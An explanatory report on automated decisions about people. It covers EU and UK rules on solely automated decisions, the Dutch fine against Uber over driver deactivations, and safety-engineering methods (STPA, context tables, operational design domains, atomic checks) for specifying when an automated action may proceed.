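Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Rijo quotes the guidelines as requiring human involvement that is "not a token review". According to the trade news site PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), said in draft guidance of March 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

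A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Losing access to paid work is at least as serious as being turned down for a credit card. But the GDPR sets no minimum duration, so a suspension that lasted ten minutes in the middle of the night would be much harder to classify than one that lasted a week.

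### Exceptions and safeguards

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means that a company can break it even if nobody has objected. Three exceptions apply:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A platform would probably try the contract exception first. It can plausibly argue that it must keep fraudulent drivers off its app to perform its contracts. It would have more trouble showing that software must make the decision alone when an employee could look at the evidence first. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of a law authorising automated decisions, but a legislature still has to pass that law. Consent is a weak basis for the reasons Stone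 and Mittelstadt give, since many drivers can't refuse without losing their income.

A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods, the correction of errors and protection against discrimination. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring qualified, because it regulated how businesses use a score but not how an agency produces one. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

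Companies must also tell people that they make automated decisions, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Since the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this has included explaining the procedure the company actually applied.

If no exception applies, a company's decision is unlawful whatever safeguards the company has, including an excellent appeals process.

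### The Uber fine

The complaint that led to the fine reached the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. It covered several subjects, and the Dutch authority dealt with them one at a time. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company €290 million for transferring data outside the European Union. On 21 August 2026 it announced the €824,990,000 fine for automated deactivations.

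The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, the AP found that Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 and also Article 13, which governs what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The Article 22 finding covers both the temporary and the permanent deactivations. CNIL reports that the AP found the decisions solely automated, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP also found them significant, because drivers with blocked accounts could not take rides or earn money from them.

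Uber says that the AP has some of the facts wrong and that the fine is disproportionate. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the fullest account of its defence. Uber calls its fraud suspensions brief and denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation. It also told Reuters that its policies include human review and that drivers can dispute a suspension.

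These points bear on different parts of the legal test. If Uber can prove that a person decided every permanent deactivation, it should defeat that part of the case. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's denial that automated systems alone made these decisions, but also its statement that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts that way. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although the second may be loosely worded. A court might also accept that some of the fraud suspensions were too brief to have a significant effect.

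Drivers' chance to dispute a suspension helps Uber's case less, because it comes after they have stopped earning. PPC Land quotes Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." A right to challenge the decision would matter more if Uber could show one of the exceptions applied. According to The Next Web, neither side had published the full decision in August, so outsiders could not check how the AP had dealt with the exceptions.

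Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total. It calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion here, so Uber's fine was a little under half the maximum.

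The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the violations. It reported in October 2026 that the company had appealed and that no court had given a final judgment. The amount of the fine could well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then. The drivers receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

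### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but it has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. The UK GDPR is still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while British law now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards.

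Article 22A keeps the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.

Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions. An organisation can base a significant automated decision on sensitive data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also can't rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that Parliament has approved in advance so that organisations needn't weigh it against people's rights. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, so a platform that automatically suspends drivers for fraud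 would need a different legal basis for using their data.

Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Under Article 22D, ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation if Parliament approves. They can also specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so which decisions the scheme covers could change without a new Act.

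The Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate but similar rules for police forces and other law enforcement bodies, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Under these rules, a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse.

In draft guidance titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), the British data protection regulator, the ICO, explains how it interprets the new articles. Under the draft, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If a shop decides which payment cards to take and its till rejects the others, a human made the decision and the till only applied it.

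Under this reading, a platform might argue that managers made the decision when they set a minimum rating of, say, 4.6, and that the software only applied it. The argument seems weak because an average of customers' scores, unlike the type of card a shopper holds, evaluates how a particular person works. The ICO also treats a lettings platform that screens tenants partly on ratings from past landlords as making decisions. But that platform analyses several kinds of data together, and the draft doesn't cover a fixed threshold applied to a single rating. A fraud model that infers dishonesty from a driver's routes is a much clearer case of automated decision-making.

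For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says that the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. In the ICO's example of a decision with enough human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

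When the ICO looked at automated recruitment, it found that many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, though often no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, is not final. The ICO published it for consultation in March 2026, and it says it will inform a later statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In November 2026, the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. A court could also interpret "meaningful" differently from the ICO.

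### When an official does decide: the duty to inquire

Article 22C no longer applies once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if software strongly influenced the result. A driver whose case gets a real review can therefore have fewer specific rights than one suspended by software alone. Administrative law provides some of the missing protection if the decision-maker is a public authority, such as a council that licenses taxi drivers, but it does not bind a private platform.

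The relevant duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) uses the case to work out what officials owe people when they rely on AI. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives, so it had to select pupils for the grammar schools before term began. The education secretary doubted it could do this in time, particularly as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

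Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

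Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the case. Suppose a council's software recommends suspending a taxi driver's licence because of suspicious detours. The licensing officer should find out whether a road was closed that day. On Huq's view, the officer should also ask whether the software suits this purpose and how reliable it is, for instance whether anyone has tested it on routes with roadworks. How much the officer must ask depends on the statute granting the power to suspend and on how much the decision relies on the software. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key input data came from or how good it is.

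Later courts have spelled out the limit of this duty. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. They don't step in just because another inquiry would have been sensible. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

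The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. If an official relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that ignoring it is irrational, and judges can rule on that basis without adopting a new test. This is plausible and has the advantage of needing no change in the law. But drivers who challenged a suspension would still have to show that the gap in the council's knowledge was that serious, which would be hard if the vendor kept the software's error rates secret. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has also lectured on where judicial review is, and is not yet, suited to examining automated decisions.

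### Changes under way in Europe and the United States

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would loosen Article 22 by turning it from a right of the individual into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that the text would expressly let a company decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would remove the main obstacle to the contract exception, and in PPC Land's view the Uber case would have looked different under it. The change was still a proposal when the AP fined Uber, and in October 2026 Rijo still described the existing Article 22 as the law.

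The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used for certain purposes, including making decisions about ending work relationships and monitoring and evaluating workers. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them.

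These duties only partly overlap with Article 22. The GDPR covers both simple ratings thresholds and machine-learning models, but a program that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. A platform that met Article 26 by appointing a trained overseer would still break Article 22 if the overseer watched the system as a whole while it suspended individual drivers without review.

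As first adopted, the AI Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for employment systems, so companies need to check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

California has the nearest deadline in the United States. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and Rijo reports that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about work, including the suspension of independent contractors. Businesses will have to notify people before using the technology on them, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. As in Britain, human involvement exempts a decision only if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the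 result. PPC Land describes a federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, that would require organisations that use profiling to make decisions about people's healthcare, housing or jobs to tell those people and let them opt out.

### One suspension under EU and UK law

Suppose a platform uses the same fraud model in Paris and London. In each city, the model flags a driver for taking long detours, and the software suspends the driver's account for a week. No employee looks at the case first, but drivers can appeal to a trained member of staff.

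| Question | Paris (EU law) | London (UK law) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the model judges the driver's honesty from trip data | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes, since the appeal comes only afterwards | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes, the driver loses a week's income from the app | Yes; the ICO's draft gives a bank account frozen for suspected fraud as a comparable example |
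| May software decide alone? | Only under an exception, and the contract exception looks weak because staff could have checked first | Yes, if the platform has a valid legal basis other than a recognised legitimate interest and uses no sensitive data |
| Are there safeguards? | The appeal helps only if an exception applies | The appeal may be enough if drivers also get information about the decision and can respond to it |
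| Likely result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Now suppose the platform hires a reviewer in each city who must approve every suspension. The reviewer sees the driver's name and the word "fraud", but not the route, and clicks "confirm" within a few seconds. In Paris this is a token review, so the decision is still solely automated and unlawful. In London it fails the ICO's criteria, because the reviewer hasn't considered the data behind the flag and so can't exercise real discretion. Agreeing with the software every time wouldn't by itself prove that the review is inadequate, since the flags might all be correct, but a reviewer can't check them without seeing the route.

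Adding a reviewer may have left the London platform worse off. If its managers believe a human is making the decisions, they may conclude that Article 22C doesn't apply and stop offering the safeguards. The suspension would then be unlawful in London too.

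## Specifying the conditions under which an action is allowed

A reviewer who can see a driver's route still has to know what to look for, and software needs even more exact instructions. "It depends on the context" must be replaced with a list of *required conditions*, which are facts that must hold before an action may proceed. If one of them does not hold, no other evidence can make up for it.

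Safety engineers have methods for drawing up such lists. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, is useful here because it focuses on the situations in which commands become dangerous.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Many losses occur without any component failing, although older methods of hazard analysis focus mostly on component failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when drivers could not move their rental cars off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries moved the cars while their engines were off, so the devices disabled them, as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, where surrounding conditions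 can make a command unsafe even when every part of the control loop works properly.

Analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent. A loss can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable, so the method can cover a driver's lost income as well as an injury. For the conveyor, the losses might be injury, damaged products or equipment, and lost production.

They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A hazard has to be something the designers can control. It also shouldn't contain the word "unsafe", since the purpose of the list is to say what unsafe means. The conveyor has at least four:

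- The belt moves while a person is within reach of it.
- The belt moves after an operator has stopped it and before an operator has released it.
- The belt carries a product that the station isn't set up for.
- The line stands idle when it could run.

Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Higher controllers have authority over lower ones. Each controller has a *process model*, its picture of what it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. In the factory, the planner and the operator can both send commands to the machine controller that drives the belt. The diagram might show that nobody has decided whose command takes priority, or that the planner gets no signal when the operator presses pause. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the structure sometimes makes such flaws "painfully obvious".

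The analysts then take each command in the diagram and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas say that there are provably no others.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Restarting the conveyor | Suspending a driver |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when it should | The belt stays idle although parts are waiting and nobody is near | A driver who is cheating passengers keeps working |
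| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The belt restarts while someone is clearing a jam | The platform suspends a driver who took a detour around a closed road |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The belt restarts before the warning horn has finished | The suspension starts while a passenger is in the car |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Doesn't apply, because a restart is a single command | The suspension continues after the driver has disproved the suspicion |

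Analysts write each *unsafe control action* in five parts: the controller, the way the action is unsafe, the command, the context and the hazard. For example, the planner sends a restart command while a person is in the cell (the enclosed area around the station), so the belt moves within that person's reach. The context must describe the actual state of the factory. "The planner restarts the belt because it wrongly registers the cell as empty" would be a mistake at this stage, since it gives only one of the possible causes.

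Reversing the statement gives the constraint that the planner must not send a restart command while a person is in the cell. Analysts record this constraint even if the cell already has a light curtain that stops the belt when someone reaches in, because the curtain may fail.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could happen. The cell may have no sensor for people, the sensor may lag, or the planner may receive a correct signal and fail to act on it. A correct command can also be delayed or otherwise go wrong on its way to the motor. These causes need different repairs, since a better sensor would not fix a planner that fails to act on the signal.

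### The conveyor's eight contexts

Early users of STPA had no set procedure for finding dangerous contexts and could easily overlook some. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) introduced the *context table*. Analysts choose the facts that matter, list every combination of their values, and decide whether a given command would be hazardous in each.

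Suppose the engineers choose three yes-or-no facts for the restart command: whether an operator has paused the line, whether a person is in the cell, and whether the right product is loaded. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts.

| Line paused? | Person in the cell? | Right product loaded? | Restart acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | **Yes** | No hazard |
| No | No | No | No | Could damage the product or station |
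| No | Yes | Yes | No | Could injure the person |
| No | Yes | No | No | Could injure the person and cause damage |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Overrides the operator, who may be about to return |
| Yes | No | No | No | Overrides the operator and could cause damage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Overrides the operator and could injure someone |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | All three problems |

Restarting is acceptable in only one context, and changing any one of its three facts makes it unacceptable. Each fact is therefore a required condition. If *P* means that the line is paused, *H* that a person is in the cell and *R* that the right product is loaded, the rule is:

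restart allowed ⇔ (not *P*) and (not *H*) and *R*

Starting the belt can be unsafe even when the line is paused, the cell is empty and the right product is loaded, because the operator may have stepped out to fetch a tool and will expect to find the belt stopped when they return. This is the most tempting exception to allow, because nothing seems to be in the way.

Other tables include conditions that are not always required. In Thomas's example of a train door controller, the doors may open if the train has stopped at a platform, or if it has stopped anywhere and there is an emergency. The train must always be stopped, but it doesn't have to be at a platform in an emergency. Engineers can combine the two alternatives into a single required condition, "at a platform or in an emergency".

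In some contexts, every option is hazardous. Thomas also analysed a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant, using four facts that combine into 16 contexts. In seven of them, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. A fire on a moving train makes it dangerous both to open the doors and to keep them shut. A list of conditions can't make either choice safe. For the train, Thomas suggests changing the design to let passengers escape into other carriages and to apply the brakes at once.

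A more serious problem arises when nobody thought to include a relevant fact. Suppose the belt runs on into a second cell, where a technician is working. The line isn't paused, the first cell is empty and the right product is loaded, so the planner restarts the belt and injures the technician. Adding a fourth fact, whether anyone is in the second cell, would double the table to 16 contexts and split the one acceptable context in two. Restarting would be acceptable only in the one where the second cell is empty. With only three facts, the planner can't distinguish between them.

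Thomas warns that the procedure still depends on the user's ability to identify the relevant facts, but suggests finding them by working down from the hazards. For a machine that treats tumours with radiation, the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. This depends on where the patient is relative to the beam, and so on the position of the table and the patient's position on it. For the conveyor, the hazard was the belt moving while a person is *within reach of it*. Engineers who started from those words would ask where people can reach the belt, and would probably find the second cell.

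The facts needed to decide whether an action is allowed depend on the kind of action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's system for controlling software agents. For an action such as publishing data, the relevant facts include who can see the destination, whose account the agent is using, whether the data is sensitive and whether anyone can reverse the action. In tests on 96 recorded action sequences, removing these facts made the system worse at deciding which actions to allow and which to send for review.

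Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of contexts, so ten facts produce 1,024. Thomas devised rules and software to fill in tables of that size. Each fact also needs a source. If the planner receives no signal from the second cell, it can't enforce a condition about that cell, and the engineers have to install a sensor or give the decision to someone who can see the cell.

### The operational design domain

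A complete list of conditions can still fail if the equipment that checks them is used in circumstances it wasn't built for. Engineers call the stated conditions a system was built for its *operational design domain*. The term is most familiar from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might restrict a car to motorways in dry weather. For the conveyor, the domain might specify the types of product, the maximum load, the lighting level and the longest acceptable network delay. The designers of the anti-theft device apparently assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen. That is reasonable in a car park, but a car parked on a ferry also moves with its engine off.

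The required conditions in the table apply to a particular action, such as an empty cell for a restart, while the operational design domain includes the conditions for trusting the system's sensors, such as adequate lighting for the camera that checks the cell. In a power cut, the camera might report an empty cell while a person stood in the dark. The engineers should therefore add "the station is within its operational design domain" to the required conditions and give the system a way to check it, such as a light meter.

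Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the underlying logic formally. Engineers usually prove that a system is safe by analysing a model of it. The proof carries over to the real machine only if certain assumptions hold:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

If an assumption fails, the real system may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of machines, and found that researchers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague. Such vagueness is worrying for the conveyor, because a proof that the planner never restarts the belt with someone in the cell might depend on how quickly the camera detects a person.

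Engineers can turn some of these conditions into monitors that run alongside the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a monitor that checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. Another project wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris and tested them in simulation and on physical equipment. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A factory should therefore test the boundaries of its domain on the actual line.

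The domain may also have to shrink when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI models and derives the constraint that, in this case, either the safeguards must be improved or the model must be restricted to what the existing ones can cover. If the manufacturer replaced the conveyor's planner with a more capable model, it could limit the new planner to suggesting restarts until engineers had repeated the tests.

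### Required conditions and weighted scores

Many automated systems work differently. They combine the evidence into a score and act if the score is high enough. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that this is the wrong structure for deciding whether an action may go ahead. Lavi, an independent researcher, proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the required conditions, each either 1 (met) or 0 (not met), then:

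allow the action ⇔ *C*₁ = *C*₂ = … = *C*ₙ = 1

In Lavi's proposal, the system does not act unless the specified conditions are met. It may instead wait, ask for more information or escalate the case to a person. Lavi wants designers to treat these as proper outcomes rather than errors. The proposal is conceptual. Lavi reports no deployment and leaves the choice of conditions to people who know each field.

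Lavi's main example is a platform that wants to disable a user's account immediately. Automated systems have flagged the account repeatedly, its behaviour resembles known abuse, the model's confidence is high, and the account has a suspicious history. But nobody has verified the context. Someone may have hijacked the user's device, or other users may have coordinated false reports. Lavi gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented to show how a score could hide the problem.

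| Signal | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated flags | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 |
| Similarity to known abuse | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 |
| Model confidence | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |
| Suspicious history | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1200 |
| Context verification | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.8075** |

With a threshold of 0.75, the platform disables the account. The missing verification lowers the score by only 0.1, and the other signals are strong enough to keep it above the threshold. Under Lavi's rule, the platform would have to escalate the case or ask for information, however strong the other signals were. Some legal duties also can't be offset by stronger evidence. Uber was fined because human review was missing, and stronger evidence of fraud would not have replaced that review.

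Suitable weights can repair a scoring system without turning it into an explicit set of hard constraints, although Lavi also claims that no choice of weights can do so. Lavi's proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves, but designers can choose weights that prevent this. If the weights add up to 1 and no signal can exceed 1, a failed condition with weight *w* limits the score to 1 − *w*. With a threshold of 0.75, failing any condition with a weight above 0.25 therefore blocks the action. If the platform raised the weight of context verification to 0.30 and reduced the others in proportion, the account above would score about 0.63 and stay open.

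There are good reasons to make vetoes explicit rather than leave them implicit in the weights. A threshold of 0.75 allows at most three implicit vetoes, since four weights above 0.25 would add up to more than 1. Changing the threshold can also remove an implicit veto. If a manager later lowered the threshold to 0.65 to catch more fraud, an unverified case could score up to 0.70 and pass, and the manager might never notice that the veto was gone.

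The platform gave context verification a heavy weight to stop unverified suspensions, but this also makes it easier to suspend people on weaker evidence once somebody has verified the context. With a weight of 0.10, a fully verified case needed an average of about 0.72 on the other signals to reach the threshold. With a weight of 0.30, it needs only about 0.64. An explicit veto avoids this side effect because meeting the condition adds nothing to the score.

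Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to meet a required condition. Lavi's conditions are either met or not, but a camera may report a 3% chance that someone is in the cell, and an investigator may have checked only some of the possible explanations for a suspicious pattern. Scores are useful for these decisions. For example, the platform could combine the four fraud signals into one score, require that score to reach 0.75, and separately require context verification, so that no amount of fraud evidence could replace the verification.

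### The cost of strict conditions

Each added condition is another chance to refuse a valid action by mistake. Suppose an action has eight required conditions, all of them met, and the system recognizes each one as met 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system allows the action with probability 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923, so it refuses about 7.7% of valid actions. With 20 conditions, it would refuse about 18%. To limit mistaken refusals to 1% with eight conditions, the system would have to recognize each one as met about 99.87% of the time.

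More conditions don't necessarily make the system safer. If a restart is unsafe only because a person is in the cell, seven other conditions won't prevent it when the system fails to detect that person. A second, independent sensor could detect a person the first one missed. If each sensor misses a person 1% of the time and the planner restarts only when both report an empty cell, both will miss the person once in 10,000 times. But if each also wrongly reports a person in an empty cell 1% of the time, this condition will block about 2% of safe restarts instead of 1%.

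The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on the action. A refusal that leaves a conveyor idle loses some production, but one that prevents a platform from suspending a dangerous driver leaves passengers at risk. This is why STPA treats failing to act as one of the ways control becomes unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 aircraft accident in Moscow that shows how dangerous it can be for a system to refuse an action. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the system deployed the thrust reversers only if switches on the wheels indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate, and the system refused to deploy the reversers. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.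 The condition was sensible, but the system checked it poorly, and the pilots didn't know that the system had refused.

A fact belongs on the list of required conditions only if the action would be wrong without it, whatever else was true. Evidence that helps but could be replaced by other evidence belongs in a score. Designers also have to decide what happens after a refusal and how to handle conditions that change after the check.

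### How well STPA finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, write that in every evaluation comparing it with older techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence is more mixed.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

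| Method | Average share of the safety requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 88 minutes |

The students identified the most safety requirements with STPA, and a wider range of them, but they also took the longest. This contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first figure "recall", which usually means the proportion found of everything there was to find. But the three figures add up to 1, so they seem to show each method's share of the reported requirements. They don't measure how many dangers all three methods missed.

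In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars and found that they gave similar results. They tested only one system, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that STPA always finds many more problems than FMEA.

The most favourable evidence comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Experts from the agency and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. They found real flaws that those teams had overlooked, including flaws in requirements and in how people interacted with the automation. The organisers also compared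 the results with safety problems that had emerged in service, which neither group of analysts had known about.

This is more realistic than an experiment with students. But the report's conclusions come largely from surveys of the participants, and one of its two authors also co-wrote the handbook. Most participants thought STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but that is much easier to judge after the crashes. A second team may also find new flaws in a system whatever method the team uses.

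The results of STPA depend heavily on who does the analysis. When the same people apply it to the same system twice, their findings agree only weakly to moderately, though similar methods do no better. Thomas and Van Houdt say success is limited unless the team has training, practice on real projects and an experienced facilitator. They recommend including specialists from different fields who are willing to discover gaps in their own knowledge. For the conveyor, the team should include the operators who clear the jams, since they are likely to know that people also work in the second cell.

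Some analysts now use language models to help with STPA, and these tools can introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies several hazards. For example, a tool might send out a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors, or someone might tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. A factory that used a language model to list the conditions for its language-model planner would have to check that list with particular care, because both models might overlook the same fact.

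## Checking an action when it takes effect, and what to do if it is refused

Even a complete list of required conditions gives little protection if the software checks them too early, because they must still hold when the conveyor starts to move.

### The execution gap

D'Agati and colleagues divide the interval between a decision and its effect into steps. The times below are invented, but the last few milliseconds are similar to delays they measured.

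| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Decision | The planner decides to restart the belt, assuming that nobody has paused the line |
| 3,000 ms | Confirmation | An operator approves the restart on a screen |
| 3,002 ms | Check | A gateway compares the planner's assumptions with a stored copy of the line's state |
| 3,004 ms | Release | The gateway sends the command to the machine controller |
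| 3,007 ms | **Pause** | A second operator presses pause to clear a jam |
| 3,012 ms | Effect | The controller carries out the restart and the belt moves |

If the second operator had pressed pause at 2,500 ms, the check would have blocked the restart. At 3,500 ms, the pause would have stopped a moving belt. The dangerous period is the 10 ms between the check and the effect, plus a short time before the check, because the gateway will miss a pause that has not yet reached the stored copy.

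An expiry time on the command would not help here. Even if the gateway rejected any command more than five seconds old, this one would still pass.

### Why the check and the action have to be one step

Checking again immediately before releasing the command shortens the dangerous interval but doesn't remove it, because the state can still change after the last check. Fernandez (2026) proves this in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*.

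Fernandez models a system as a series of steps from one state to another. Some steps are actions by the agent, which the checker can allow or refuse. Others are events in the environment, such as an operator pressing pause. In a *split* system, checking an action and carrying it out are separate steps. In an *atomic* system they are one step, so no event can come between them.

The proof constructs a sequence that goes wrong. Let *s* be a state in which the restart is admissible, and *s\** the state after the pause, in which it is not:

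*s* → checker approves the restart → operator pauses the line, giving *s\** → system restarts the belt in *s\**

The checker gave the right answer about *s*, so a better policy would not have prevented the error. An atomic system can't produce this sequence. If it acts before the pause, the restart is admissible. If it acts after the pause, it evaluates the restart in *s\** and doesn't carry it out.

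The argument needs several assumptions:

- In some state, the checker allows an admissible action that an outside event could make inadmissible. Fernandez states this as two separate conditions, but the proof needs one state that meets both.
- The checker can't prevent, delay or reorder outside events.
- An outside event can happen at any point between the check and the action.
- The checker knows the present state but not future ones.

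The gap between the check and the action does no harm if nothing else can change the state while the system is working. Engineers can also close the gap by locking the relevant state from before the check until after the action. Fernandez counts such a lock as a way of building an atomic system, so it is not a counterexample.

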